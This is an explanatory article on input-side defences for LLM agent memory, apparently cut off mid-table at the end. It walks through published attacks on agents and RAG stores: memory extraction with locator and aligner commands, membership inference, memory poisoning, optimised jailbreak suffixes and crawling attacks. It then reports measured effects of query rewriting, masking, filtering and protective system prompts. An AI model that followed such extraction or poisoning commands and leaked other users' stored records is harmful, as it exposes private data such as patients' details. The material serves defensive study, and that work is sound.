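# Input-side defences for LLM agent memory: rewriting, filtering, summarising, shuffling and truncating what the model receives

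## How agent memory works and how it leaks

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to work out how to do a task, then does it by running code, searching a website or calling some other tool. Many agents also have a memory, a store of records from past interactions that the agent searches when it receives a new task. A record typically contains a past user's query and the agent's solution. For example, suppose a doctor asked a hospital's agent last month how many patients on a certain drug returned within thirty days, and the agent wrote code to answer the question. The agent can look up that code when another doctor asks something similar today.

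This saves work, but it also puts the first doctor's query, including patient details, in the text the model reads while serving the second doctor. Anyone who can query the agent may be able to make the model repeat that text. In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) carried out such an attack on two agents and named it MEXTRA, for memory extraction.

One family of defences works on the model's input. These defences may rewrite or refuse the query, fetch fewer records, or summarise, reorder or alter the text before the model reads it. The possible effect of each defence depends on where it acts in the memory cycle.

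### The memory cycle

Wang and colleagues write the memory as M, a set of m records. Each record is a pair (qᵢ, sᵢ), where qᵢ is an old query and sᵢ is the solution the agent produced for it.

The cycle starts when a user sends a new query q. The agent compares q with the old queries in memory, using a scoring function f(q, qᵢ) that rates how alike two queries are, and picks out the k records with the best scores. The number k is the retrieval depth. In symbols, the retrieved records are

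E(q, M) = {(qᵢ, sᵢ) : f(q, qᵢ) is in the top k}

Agents measure the similarity between queries in different ways. Some turn each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compare the lists. Others use edit distance, which counts the character changes needed to turn one query into the other. A system can also set a similarity threshold, the minimum score a record needs to be retrieved.

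Next the agent puts a prompt together. First comes the system prompt C, with the standing instructions and the descriptions of the tools. The retrieved records follow as worked examples, and the user's query comes last. The model reads all of it and produces a solution s:

LLM(C || E(q, M) || q) = s

The symbol || means joining texts end to end. The agent then runs the solution s with its tools T to produce the output o = Execute(s, T). If this succeeds, the agent may add the new pair (q, s) to its memory, and the next user's search will cover it too.

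The second formula uses q twice, as the search key inside E(q, M) and as an instruction at the end of the prompt. Neither formula has a term for who wrote qᵢ.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds documents found by a search to the model's prompt, and it finds them in the same way. Much of the evidence on input-side defences comes from RAG document stores, so the differences between RAG and agent memory matter. Chen, Pang and Wang (2026) point out in *MRMMIA* that system designers assemble a RAG database in advance, while an agent's memory fills up during use with whatever its users say. A RAG system also answers in text, whereas an agent may answer by running code or clicking a button, which changes what an attacker has to ask for.

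### The information part and the command part

An attacker who wants to read the store has to get two things done with one piece of text. The search must fetch records worth having, and the model must then repeat them. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, who attacked RAG document stores, therefore built each extraction query as a sum:

q = {information} + {command}

The information part steers retrieval, and the command part tells the model to repeat what the search found. In the notation above, the information part acts through the q inside E(q, M), and the command part acts through the second q, which the model reads as an instruction. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds the same construction in most earlier attacks on RAG systems and agent memory.

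The content of the information part depends on the attacker's aim. An untargeted attack tries to obtain as many records as possible, so Zeng and colleagues used random passages from a crawl of the web so that each query would retrieve different records. Of 250 such queries against a store of company emails, 116 led GPT-3.5-turbo to copy stored text word for word. A targeted attack seeks a particular kind of fact, such as phone numbers or cases of one disease, and mentions it in the information part. With 250 targeted queries against a store of medical dialogues, they extracted 148 dialogue passages about the chosen diseases, again from GPT-3.5-turbo.

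The two parts are not fully separable, though. Zeng and colleagues also tried four commands of increasing length, the first of them empty. The longest reduced the number of different documents the search returned, possibly because it took up so much of each query that all the queries became similar. With no command, or a very short one, the search returned a wide range of documents but little leaked. So a defence that removes or rewrites the command will usually affect retrieval too. It may even bring a wider range of records into the prompt while making the model less likely to repeat them.

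Extracting memory from an agent takes a more elaborate command than extracting data from a RAG system. Wang and colleagues found that a general request to repeat the context fails on agents. An agent's prompt is full of tool descriptions and task instructions, so the command has to single out the old queries. An agent may also be unable to print text. A shopping agent, for example, can only search and click, so the attacker has to get the queries out through one of those actions. MEXTRA's command therefore has two parts, a "locator" that specifies what to reveal and an "aligner" that fits the output to the agent's ordinary workflow.

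The basic version of MEXTRA assumes an attacker who knows only the agent's field and task. It varies the phrasing of its queries to reach different records, and its queries have no separate information part. A stronger version, for an attacker who has worked out that the agent finds records by comparing meanings, adds an information part in Zeng and colleagues' sense by putting a topical phrase before the command.

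### Extraction, membership inference and poisoning

MEXTRA is an extraction attack that uses a series of queries to try to make the system reveal stored records. The attacker starts without the records and wants to cover as much of the store as possible. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) explains that varied queries help, and that a later attack called ADAM goes further by adapting its queries to the responses it has already received.

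In membership inference, the attacker has a candidate statement and wants to know whether it is in the agent's memory. Chen and colleagues define the attack on a chat agent as a function that takes a statement x and returns 1 if x is in memory and 0 if not. Under their main rule, x counts as a member only if it is identical to a stored item. They ask the agent several questions about details of the statement, such as the date or place, and ask how it knows. Another model then scores the answers against x.

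Tests of the attack used Mem0 and MemGPT, two memory systems for chat agents, with a small open model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) and an attacker who saw only the agent's replies. The attack recognised between 45% and 91% of the statements in memory, depending on the system and the dataset, when its cut-off was set to wrongly flag only 1% of the statements that were not in memory. The memory in these tests belongs to a single user, so the attacker must be able to talk to that user's agent.

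This leak is serious even though the agent outputs no record, because knowing that a particular medical note is in the store can be enough to harm the patient. It is also hard for several of the defences to stop. Questions about a date or a shop contain no command to repeat anything, so a filter that looks for such commands has little to detect.

In memory poisoning, by contrast, the attacker gets harmful text stored, and the text affects later sessions because the agent treats old records as examples to follow. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, an attack that needs only ordinary queries and no write access to the database, because the agent itself stores the malicious record at the last step of the cycle. MINJA's reported success rates are over 95% for getting records stored and, on most datasets, over 70% for misleading the agent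 afterwards. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) objects that these figures come largely from idealised settings. The vulnerability is hard to remove because, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), writing and retrieving a lot makes memory useful on long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities to poison it.

### What MEXTRA extracted

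Wang and colleagues attacked two agents, both running on GPT-4o. EHRAgent answers clinicians' questions about electronic health records by writing and running code, and it uses edit distance to retrieve four records per query. RAP (Retrieval-Augmented Planning) shops on a simulated website and compares embeddings to retrieve three records. Each memory held 200 records, whose queries came from research datasets rather than real customers or clinicians. The attackers knew only what each agent was for and used 30 attack prompts against each.

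| | EHRAgent (health records) | RAP (online shopping) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval depth k | 4 | 3 |
| Different records retrieved over 30 prompts | 55 | 27 |
| Different stored queries extracted | 50 | 26 |
| Extraction efficiency | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Share of prompts that extracted all k queries | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Share of prompts that extracted at least one | 0.83 | 0.90 |

The attack obtained a quarter of the health agent's memory and 13% of the shopping agent's. The efficiency figure divides the number of extracted queries by the largest number that the attack could possibly have extracted. With n prompts and k records per prompt that maximum is n × k, so

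EHRAgent: 50 / (30 × 4) = 50 / 120 = 0.42

RAP: 26 / (30 × 3) = 26 / 90 = 0.29

The attack's efficiency on the health agent was only 0.42, mainly because the search kept returning the same records. The 30 prompts had room for 120 records in total, but only 55 different ones appeared, and the model leaked 50 of them. The efficiency is therefore the product of the share of places filled by different records (55/120, or 46%) and the share of those records that leaked (50/55, or 91%). For the shopping agent, the two shares are 30% and 96%.

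Without the aligner, the attack extracted 6 queries instead of 26 from RAP, the shopping agent, and 36 instead of 50 from EHRAgent. An agent that cannot print free text is therefore harder for an unskilled attacker to exploit, but it is still vulnerable to one who knows how it works.

Some features of the experiment make the attack look stronger or limit what can be inferred from it. Each prompt could run up to three times, so 30 prompts may have meant more than 30 queries. The memory did not change during the test, whereas a live agent might have stored some of the attack prompts as new records. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the figures do not show how a current one would respond. Wang and colleagues also varied the agents' memory settings, including the scoring function and the retrieval depth, and found that these greatly affected how much leaked.

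Efficiency is also a poor measure of a defence. Its denominator includes k, so cutting k from 4 to 1 could raise the attack's efficiency even as fewer records leak. The number of extracted queries is a safer measure.

### The assumption that all users share one memory

MEXTRA depends on agents that have no session control and keep one memory for all users, a condition Wang and colleagues acknowledge among their paper's limitations. If each user u had a separate memory Mᵤ, the attacker's search would return E(q, Mᵤ), which contains only the attacker's own past queries. No wording of the query could extract other users' records, because those records would never reach the prompt.

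Gao and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mem0 already tie each user's long-term memory to a unique identifier, and they consider extraction through a user's own queries impossible under that arrangement. (Separating users does not cover data that an agent passes to outside tools, which is another route altogether.) There is a softer version too, in which users share a store but the system checks permissions at retrieval. Lin and colleagues state the requirement as

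R(q, π, M) ⊆ {m ∈ M : π ∈ scope(m)}

where R is what the search returns, π is the person asking, and scope(m) is the set of people who may see record m. They cite experiments with synthetic users in which any one of three measures blocked the leak between users: splitting the store, filtering it by owner, or checking ownership on the records after retrieval.

The shared memory that MEXTRA attacks is useful. Separating users' memories completely would stop the second doctor's agent from using the first doctor's code, which was the point of having the memory. Researchers keep building shared memories for this reason. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) presents one that pools reusable experience across users and keeps personal preferences apart. Its ethics statement asks for consent and for safeguards against unintended sharing in real deployments.

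An agent's experience can be hard to separate from private information. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group whose agent learns one member's crystallography methods and writes them into a shared playbook. When a colleague later asks what the group is working on, the agent's summary reveals the unpublished project, even though nobody attacked the system.

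Shared stores often bring other people's records into the prompt. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) includes a test on simulated customer service for a shop, with 53 customers and notes from 910 past sessions. In 86 of 115 tasks, the five notes that the agent retrieved included another customer's record. The agent accessed another customer's data in only one task per condition, the same as with no memory. However, these were ordinary tasks, and MEXTRA's results suggest that an attacker could get the agent to reveal the records in those prompts.

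Separation can also fail because of a bug. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a memory service that checked which organisation a request came from but not which agent had sent it, so an agent could read a record that the service's own rules barred it from reading. After a fix on 31 May 2026, none of 36 repeat attempts succeeded. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) reports that a system called AgentMemory failed a benchmark test of whether it kept users' memories separate.

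An operator who can keep users' memories separate without losing much should do that first. Input-side defences are for memories that people have reason to share, and for protection in case the separation has a flaw.

### Where the defences act

Wang and colleagues suggest possible defences in an appendix but tested none of them, so measurements have to come from other work. The cycle shows where a defence can go. Let g be whatever a defence does to the query and h whatever it does to the retrieved records. The model's step then becomes

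LLM(C || h(E(g(q), M)) || g(q)) = s

Defences on the query change g. The system may paraphrase the query, mask parts of it, shorten it or randomly alter its characters. An intent filter may also refuse the query, which ends the cycle. Since q appears twice, changing it can affect both the search and the instruction the model reads. A system could also treat the two uses differently, for instance by searching with the original query and showing the model only a paraphrase.

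Retrieval defences change E without altering the query, either by lowering k or by raising the similarity threshold. They limit how many records an attacker can reach, which was already the weaker of the two factors for MEXTRA. They don't affect the command, so any record that is still retrieved is as exposed as before.

Defences on the records change h. The system may summarise the retrieved records, reorder them or randomly alter their wording before they enter the prompt. Even if the command part then succeeds completely, it may obtain only the altered version.

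This last group counts as input-side because the model's input is everything inside the brackets of the formula, including records that the current user never typed. These defences act after the search has used the user's query, but they finish before the answering model generates any text. An output-side defence would have to inspect the solution s or the result o, after that model had already processed the private text. Summarising usually requires a separate language model, which receives the records in full, but the model that receives the attacker's instructions is given only the summary.

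## Rewriting and masking the user's query

In query rewriting, a second language model rewrites the user's query q before it reaches the agent. In the notation of the memory cycle, this model is the function g, and the agent receives g(q) instead of q.

Many RAG systems rewrite queries for reasons unrelated to security, such as correcting typing errors, clarifying ambiguous wording and adding missing context. Rewriting might also disable an extraction query, because it may remove or break the command before the query reaches the answering model. How often that happens depends a lot on the operator's instructions to the rewriting model.

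### What the rewriting model does

In *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested a RAG document store in which both the search and the answering model receive only a rewritten version of the user's query. The user sees neither the rewritten query nor the retrieved documents.

The rewriting model was GPT-4o, instructed to act as an expert copy-editor. It had to put the text in its own words, keep the same information at roughly the same length, and leave out no crucial detail. *LightDefense* (2025), a paper on a different defence, gives a shorter instruction to paraphrase the sentences and return only the paraphrase. Asking for only the paraphrase is useful because the system passes on whatever the rewriting model returns, so a friendly opening line would end up in the query too.

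Both instructions require a faithful paraphrase, which is a problem for a defence because a faithful paraphrase keeps any commands in the text. Naseh and colleagues print one query, about a sensor for spherical robots, before and after rewriting. Nearly every phrase changes, but the closing request to answer only "yes", "no" or "I don't know" remains.

An operator who wants the rewriting model to remove commands has to tell it to. *Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a rewriting model intended to clarify what the user wanted and neutralise hostile patterns.

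Here is an invented and harmless example of how that could work. A doctor types this to the hospital's agent:

"need pts on warfarin who came bak within 30 days, how many?? write the answer as a limerick"

The limerick stands in for the command part. A rewriting model with instructions to return only the clinical question might produce:

"How many patients taking warfarin returned to hospital within 30 days?"

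The rewrite removed the command part of the query and improved the information part. If the sender had been an attacker who wrote a real extraction command instead of the limerick, the search would still put other doctors' warfarin records into the prompt, but the prompt would no longer contain an instruction to repeat them.

The rewriting model is a language model reading hostile text, so it can make mistakes. Because it runs before the search, it has no records to reveal. However, an attacker who suspects the query is being rewritten can try to disguise the command as part of the question.

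### Where the idea came from

Paraphrasing began as a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested paraphrasing against an attack that adds a short string of apparent gibberish to a harmful request. An optimiser finds the string by trying small changes over 500 steps. The researchers expected a paraphrase to preserve a normal instruction but not reproduce the string exactly enough for it to work.

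Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrase each prompt, with a limit of 100 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and passed the result to three small open models. They used AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday instructions, to measure how their defences affected ordinary answers. Paraphrased instructions worked well in most settings but sometimes made the model's answers worse. They therefore recommended combining paraphrasing with a detector and rewriting only the prompts that it flags, so that a false alarm leads to a reworded query instead of a refusal.

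They also tested retokenisation, which keeps the words but splits them into different tokens. A setting p controls how often the splitting program randomly skips one of its usual steps for joining characters into longer tokens, and *LightDefense* follows them in using p = 0.2. This can break a string that depends on an exact sequence of tokens. It seems unlikely to do much against an extraction command in plain English, since the model can still read every word. (Changing the characters themselves is a separate defence.)

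Later work also found that paraphrasing helps against jailbreaks, though unevenly. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Through Alignment Vulnerabilities in Out-of-Distribution Settings* (2024) found that paraphrasing reduced the attack's success rate on every model, most of all on Llama2-70b, where it fell from 75% to 24%.

These results are weak evidence about memory extraction, because the two kinds of attack fail for different reasons. The gibberish string is fragile and takes a lot of computation to find. Jain and colleagues allowed the attacker 513,000 model evaluations, and they thought the computation required was one reason attackers would find it hard to adapt to a defence. MEXTRA used 30 prompts in ordinary English, which are still commands after paraphrasing and which an attacker can reword with almost no effort.

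### Why a clearer query retrieves more

Yao and colleagues tested query rewriting against RAGCrawler, their own attack on RAG document stores. RAGCrawler sends ordinary questions that contain no extraction command and builds a graph of facts from the answers. It then finds gaps in the graph, such as a missing fix for a software fault, and sends questions about those next.

They measured coverage, the share of the store that the attack reaches. If D is the set of all documents and Dₖ(qₜ) is the set that the system uses to answer query number t, the attacker tries to maximise

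coverage = |Dₖ(q₁) ∪ Dₖ(q₂) ∪ … ∪ Dₖ(q_B)| / |D|

where B is the number of queries, here 1,000. The union means that each document counts once, however often it comes up.

With query rewriting on, RAGCrawler's coverage rose from 79.7% to 85.4% on NFCorpus, a collection of medical texts, from 49.4% to 60.1% on TREC-COVID, and from 66.1% to 74.3% on SciDocs. On a store of healthcare conversations, it fell from 80.7% to 76.7%.

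They ran two older attacks through the same system. RAGThief uses overt commands and builds each new query on the last answer. IKEA asks innocent-looking questions about keywords from earlier answers. The table gives average coverage over the four stores. The averages for the undefended system were calculated from the figures for each store.

| Attack | No rewriting | Query rewriting | Multi-query retrieval |
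|---|---|---|---|
| RAGThief | 15% | 58% | 41% |
| IKEA | 47% | 47% | 46% |
| RAGCrawler | 69% | 74% | 70% |

Query rewriting was meant to protect the store, but in the RAGThief result it nearly quadrupled the coverage of the crudest attack. Yao and colleagues explain that rewriting removed the obviously hostile endings of RAGThief's queries. That fits Zeng and colleagues' finding that a long command narrows the search.

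A rough model shows why. Treat the embedding of a query as a weighted average of the embeddings of its two parts:

e(q) ≈ w · e(information) + (1 − w) · e(command)

The command is much the same in every query. If it is long, w is small, so the queries are all close to one point and the search keeps returning the documents nearest to that point. Deleting the command sets w to 1, and the queries spread out as widely as their topics do. Real embedding models don't average this neatly, but the effect should be in the same direction.

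RAGCrawler's queries contain no command for the rewriter to delete, so its smaller gain needs another explanation. Yao and colleagues attribute it to the rewriting model stating each question's purpose more explicitly, which helps the search find more relevant and more varied documents and so gives the attacking program more facts to plan with. This is plausible, but it can't be a general rule, given the fall on the healthcare store and IKEA's mixed results, with gains on two stores and losses on the other two.

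More coverage does not necessarily mean more leaked text, because a model that has received no command will mostly answer in its own words. Yao and colleagues also scored how close the extracted text was in meaning to the stored documents, and found that rewriting did little or nothing to reduce its quality by this measure. The score fell slightly for RAGCrawler, for example from 0.618 to 0.577 on the healthcare store, and rose for RAGThief, from 0.451 to 0.633 on NFCorpus.

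These results probably overstate the problem for some agents. A RAG system answers from the retrieved documents, so even an innocent question reveals some of their content. An agent such as EHRAgent uses the retrieved records only as examples of how to write code. If someone asks it about warfarin, the proper answer is a number from the hospital database, and the old queries stay in the prompt unless a command extracts them. Removing the command should therefore protect EHRAgent better than it protects a RAG store. A chat agent that answers questions from its memory is much more like a RAG system.

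The effect of rewriting also depends on how the agent measures similarity. EHRAgent compares queries by edit distance, so the argument about embeddings doesn't apply to it. Rewriting could still change which records it retrieves, because a shorter or tidier query needs fewer edits to match short, tidy records.

An operator could avoid some of the extra retrieval by searching with the original query and giving the answering model only the rewritten one. The clutter in a crude attack would still worsen its search results, and the command would not reach the model. However, honest users would lose the better search results that rewriting gives them, and the arrangement would not help against RAGCrawler, whose queries are already clean.

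### Several rewrites of one query

In multi-query retrieval, the system writes several paraphrases of the query, searches with each and merges the results. A common merging method gives a document credit for ranking high in any list, so documents that rank high in several lists come out on top. The system passes only the top documents to the answering model. Designers use multi-query retrieval to improve search, and any effect on security is incidental.

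Yao and colleagues tested multi-query retrieval because it changes what an attacker can reach. It raised RAGThief's average coverage from 15% to 41% and barely changed the averages for the other two attacks. They argue that it brings in documents from different parts of the store, which RAGCrawler can use to plan further questions, but this made little difference to RAGCrawler's average here. Multi-query retrieval therefore gives operators no protection against these attacks.

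### Rewriting against membership inference

Membership inference can work without a command, and Naseh and colleagues built an attack of this kind, the Interrogation Attack, for RAG systems. A language model reads the target document and writes 30 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without it. Each query starts with a one-line description of the document's topic, so that the search will find the document if it is there. The attacker already knows the right answers and calculates a score:

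S = (1/n) · Σ (1 if answer i is right, minus λ if the system could not answer)

n is the number of questions and λ sets the penalty for an "I don't know" answer. A high score suggests the document is in the store.

They compared it with earlier attacks. The mask-filling attack (MBA) blanks out words in the document and asks the system to restore them. The continuation attack (S²MIA) submits the first half of the document and checks how closely the response resembles the whole document. The table shows each attack's AUC without and with rewriting by GPT-4o, on a RAG system that answers with Llama 3.1-8B. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen document from the store scores higher than a randomly chosen one from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

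| Attack | NFCorpus | TREC-COVID | SciDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask-filling | 0.989 → 0.852 | 0.988 → 0.850 | 0.998 → 0.909 |
| Continuation | 0.727 → 0.753 | 0.690 → 0.704 | 0.733 → 0.745 |
| Interrogation | 0.972 → 0.966 | 0.944 → 0.927 | 0.979 → 0.978 |

Rewriting substantially weakened only the mask-filling attack. The effect is clearer when the attacker must keep false positives low. With a cut-off that wrongly flags 1% of documents that are not stored, mask-filling recognised 92% of the stored NFCorpus documents without rewriting and 37% with it. The Interrogation Attack recognised 49% without rewriting and 51% with it.

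The searches worked almost as well after rewriting, so poor retrieval can't explain the fall. On TREC-COVID, the mask-filling queries still retrieved the target document 98% of the time. Naseh and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that mask-filling relies on the document's exact wording, which paraphrasing changes. The Interrogation Attack relies on facts, and a rewriting model that changed the facts in a question would also be useless to honest users.

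The same study also tested a very direct attack, which quotes the document and asks whether it appears in the context. Its accuracy on NFCorpus was 73% both with and without rewriting. This is further evidence that a plain request still works after it is paraphrased.

*BudgetLeak* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) compares rewriting the query with rewriting the response, again on RAG systems. The paper's own attack varies the maximum answer length from 10 to 270 tokens. If a document is in the store, the answers approach its true text faster as the limit rises, and a small model trained on a copy of the target system learns to recognise this pattern. In the test below, GPT-4o did the rewriting, Llama 3 8B answered, and the store held conversations between patients and doctors. The figures are AUCs, and those in the first column come from adding back the reductions the paper reports.

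| Attack | No rewriting | Query rewriting | Response rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation, with a threshold | 0.650 | 0.594 | 0.603 |
| Continuation, with a trained classifier | 0.686 | 0.656 | 0.636 |
| Continuation, adjusted for difficulty (DC-MIA) | 0.570 | 0.533 | 0.561 |
| Mask-filling | 0.730 | 0.647 | 0.584 |
| Interrogation | 0.820 | 0.818 | 0.490 |
| BudgetLeak | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.991 |

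Li and colleagues conclude that response rewriting is the more effective defence, but their table supports this only weakly. Response rewriting did better against three attacks and query rewriting against the other three, and most of response rewriting's overall advantage comes from reducing the Interrogation Attack to the level of guessing. That drop occurred partly because GPT-4o changed "yes" to "affirmative", which the attack's scoring rule did not accept as a match. The rewritten answer still contains the information, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could add a step to translate such answers back.

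Neither kind of rewriting did much against BudgetLeak. That attack needs control over the length of the answer, so not letting users set the length would make the attack harder.

### Replacing personal details with placeholders

Masking changes less of the query than rewriting does. The system finds the personal details in the text and replaces each one with a placeholder, leaving the rest as the user wrote it. This reduces what an attacker can obtain with a successful extraction command, but isn't meant to stop the command itself.

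The agent may store the user's query in memory, so masking a detail before storage keeps it out of both the current prompt and the memory. If the system masks only the copy that goes to the model and stores the original, the memory is as exposed as before. Similarly, if rewriting removes an attacker's command and the agent stores the rewritten query, the command doesn't stay in memory as an example for later sessions.

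*MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a masking system for agents whose memory is stored on a company's servers. First, a small language model on the user's device marks each private detail in the message and gives it a type and a level of sensitivity. The device replaces each detail with a typed, numbered placeholder, such as EMAIL_1, and keeps the originals in a local database. The server then carries out the task and updates the memory using only the masked text. Finally, the device replaces any placeholders in the response with the original values before the user sees it.

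In symbols, the server's agent C never sees the message X or an unmasked memory. It receives the masked message X_safe and a masked memory M_safe, and returns

Y_safe = C(X_safe, M_safe)

which the device then restores. The database keeps each placeholder matched to its original across sessions, so a later mention of the same address can get the same label.

The four sensitivity levels let users decide how much to mask. Level 1 covers general preferences and habits, which the system leaves alone. Level 2 covers details that could identify someone, such as a name or address. Level 3 covers information that could do serious harm if leaked, including medical and financial records. Level 4 covers passwords, access keys and anything else a thief could use immediately. A user might mask only levels 3 and 4.

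Including the type in the placeholder helps the memory remain useful, because an agent can still work out that a message gives an email address without seeing it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues compared typed placeholders with untyped ones (Mask_1) and with asterisks that the device never replaces with the original values. They tested three memory systems, all using GPT-4.1, on 615 questions about conversations with invented users. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with levels 2 to 4 masked.

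| Memory system | No masking | Asterisks | Untyped placeholders | Typed placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 65.4 | 38.7 | 58.7 | 64.1 |
| Mem0 | 68.6 | 26.8 | 63.9 | 67.9 |
| Memobase | 38.6 | 21.6 | 33.9 | 37.9 |

Typed placeholders lowered scores by at most 1.3 percentage points here, and by at most 1.6 on a second benchmark, PersonaMem-v2, whose conversations contain far fewer private details. Asterisks did much worse, but the comparison is a little unfair because a system that can't restore a masked email address will get any question asking for it wrong, however good its memory is. Untyped placeholders are a better comparison, and typed ones scored 4 to 5 points higher than those on the questions in the table.

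Whether the loss of accuracy stays small depends on the model that finds the private details. When GPT-5.2 found them for Mem0, accuracy fell from 68.6% to 32.2%, even with typed placeholders.

There is less evidence on protection. Chen, Zhao and colleagues define the risk as the probability that an attacker recovers at least one private detail from the masked messages, responses and memory. They measured protection by testing how well their models detect private details, and did not run an attack.

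The best model had a recall of 87% on the paper's own benchmark and 95% on PersonaMem-v2, compared with 78% and 89% for GPT-5.2. Recall here is an average score over all the details the model should have found, with part marks for a detail whose text, level or type is partly wrong.

A recall of 95% sounds safe, but the definition of risk concerns any private detail at all. The PersonaMem-v2 conversations contain about 119 private details per user. If the model caught each one independently with probability 0.95, the chance of catching them all would be

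0.95¹¹⁹ ≈ 0.002

or about one in 450. Even at 99% per detail it would be only 30%. The calculation is crude, because recall with part marks is not quite a catch rate and a model's errors tend to cluster. Still, masking of this quality is better seen as greatly reducing the number of details in memory than as keeping any one user's history clean.

Even perfect masking leaves some information exposed. A placeholder that marks a diagnosis reveals that the user discussed one. Research plans and business ideas may contain no personal details to mask. Membership inference could still work on the facts that remain.

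MemPrivacy's tests used each person's own conversation history, but a memory shared between users could mix up patients. If both doctors' devices start counting at PATIENT_1, a record from the first doctor could come back to the second with the wrong patient's name in it. Giving each user a separate set of labels would prevent this. The second doctor would then see some placeholders that their device can't restore, but this may not matter much, since the useful part of the old record is its code.

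Masking is harder when the agent uses tools, because it can't look up PATIENT_1 in a hospital database. Something has to put the real identifier back before the code runs, and the output may contain private details that weren't in the query. MemPrivacy's tests used questions about past conversations, so they don't show how well masking works for an agent like EHRAgent.

### Costs to ordinary users

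Rewriting sometimes changes what a query means. In an example from Naseh and colleagues, GPT-4o had to rewrite a test question about whether a text assessed the effect of dietary advice at the dentist's on oral health. It returned a statement beginning "The text inquires whether" instead of a question. They say this was rare, but it happened with a capable model that had been instructed to preserve all the information. In an agent, a misreading could be worse than a poor answer, because the agent may act on it and then store the result as an example.

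Paraphrasing can also corrupt exact strings, for example by rounding a dose, reformatting a product code or "correcting" an unusual surname. When an agent writes code to look up records, one wrong character in a patient number returns the wrong patient or none. An operator can tell the rewriting model to copy identifiers unchanged, or can swap them for placeholders before rewriting and restore them afterwards. An attacker can try to hide a command in any text that the rewriting model must copy exactly, so the copying rule should cover as little as possible.

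If an agent searches its memory by edit distance and stores old queries as users typed them, a paraphrase of a new query may be further from its best match than the original was. Rewriting queries before storage as well as before the search should reduce this mismatch if the rewriting model's style stays consistent.

Rewriting also requires an extra model call, which adds time and expense to every query, whether or not anyone is attacking. Rewriting only flagged queries, as Jain and colleagues advise, would avoid most of these calls, but it wouldn't help against RAGCrawler's questions, which contain little for a detector to flag. If the rewriting model runs on another company's servers, that company also receives the original query with all its private details.

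MemPrivacy avoids this by running its detection model on the user's device. The largest version, with 4 billion parameters, took about two seconds per message on the benchmark with many private details and under half a second on PersonaMem-v2. Those timings come from a data-centre graphics processor, so a phone would probably be slower.

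## Refusing queries that look like extraction or break policy

An intent filter accepts or refuses each query without changing its wording, whereas query rewriting alters every query and lets it through. A refusal ends the memory cycle before the search, so no records enter the prompt and the agent has no new solution to store.

The operator decides what the filter should refuse. A hospital might allow its agent to count patients and look up test results, but not to tell a user what other users have asked. Many filters score each query and refuse it if the score passes a cut-off. Moving the cut-off to catch more attacks also makes the filter refuse more legitimate queries.

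### What each kind of filter inspects

The simplest filters are pattern rules, which search the query for listed phrases or odd characters. They run almost instantly, and the operator can see why they refused a query. However, they miss any attack that uses different words, and they also block harmless queries that happen to match. In a hospital, a rule against the word "repeat" would block questions about repeat prescriptions.

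Perplexity checks look for text that doesn't resemble normal language. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a query of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's prediction of each token was, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Gibberish from an optimiser usually scores much higher, but averaging over the whole query can hide a short string. Suppose a 60-token question has a perplexity of 20, and an attacker adds a 20-token string with a perplexity of 5,000. The whole query then has a perplexity of only about 80. Scoring short stretches separately would expose the string, but it might also flag patient numbers, product codes and badly misspelt drug names. A perplexity check would also miss MEXTRA's prompts, which are ordinary English.

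Trained safety classifiers, such as Llama Guard, learn from labelled examples to tell safe text from harmful text. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* describes them as ineffective against MINJA, whose instructions sound plausible and harmless in context, but it gives no figures. Other detectors use embeddings. ControlNet, a firewall for RAG systems, flags queries whose embeddings lie far from those of ordinary queries.

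The most flexible filter uses a language model to identify the intent behind a query. Zhang, Ding and colleagues proposed this method, called intention analysis, as a defence against jailbreaks. It can recognise a reworded command that a pattern rule would miss, but it takes longer. *MemPot* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that detectors built on a language model took roughly one second per query, compared with a tenth of a second or less for ControlNet.

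All these filters inspect only the user's query, so they do nothing about instructions that arrive in documents or tool results.

### Telling the agent itself to refuse

An operator can also write the refusal rule into the agent's system prompt. This adds almost no overhead, but it acts later than a filter. The model's step is LLM(C || E(q, M) || q), and the rule is part of C, so the search has already put the private records in the prompt by the time the model reads the rule. The model that receives these records must also follow the operator's rule and ignore the attacker's command.

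*MARAGE* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such rules hold up. Its attack appends a string of about 20 tokens to a query. An optimiser adjusts the string to make the model as likely as possible to output the retrieved text word for word. It gives the most weight to the first few tokens of the retrieved text, because a model that has started copying tends to continue. Token i has weight 0.9ⁱ, so the twentieth token counts about a seventh as much as the first.

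They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with two protective system prompts, one instructing it to refuse any request to copy text from its prompt and the other to reject jumbled or nonsensical input. The table shows the share of attempts in which the output contained the entire retrieved text. The hand-written attack uses the kind of plain command that Zeng and colleagues introduced.

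| System prompt | Hand-written attack | MARAGE |
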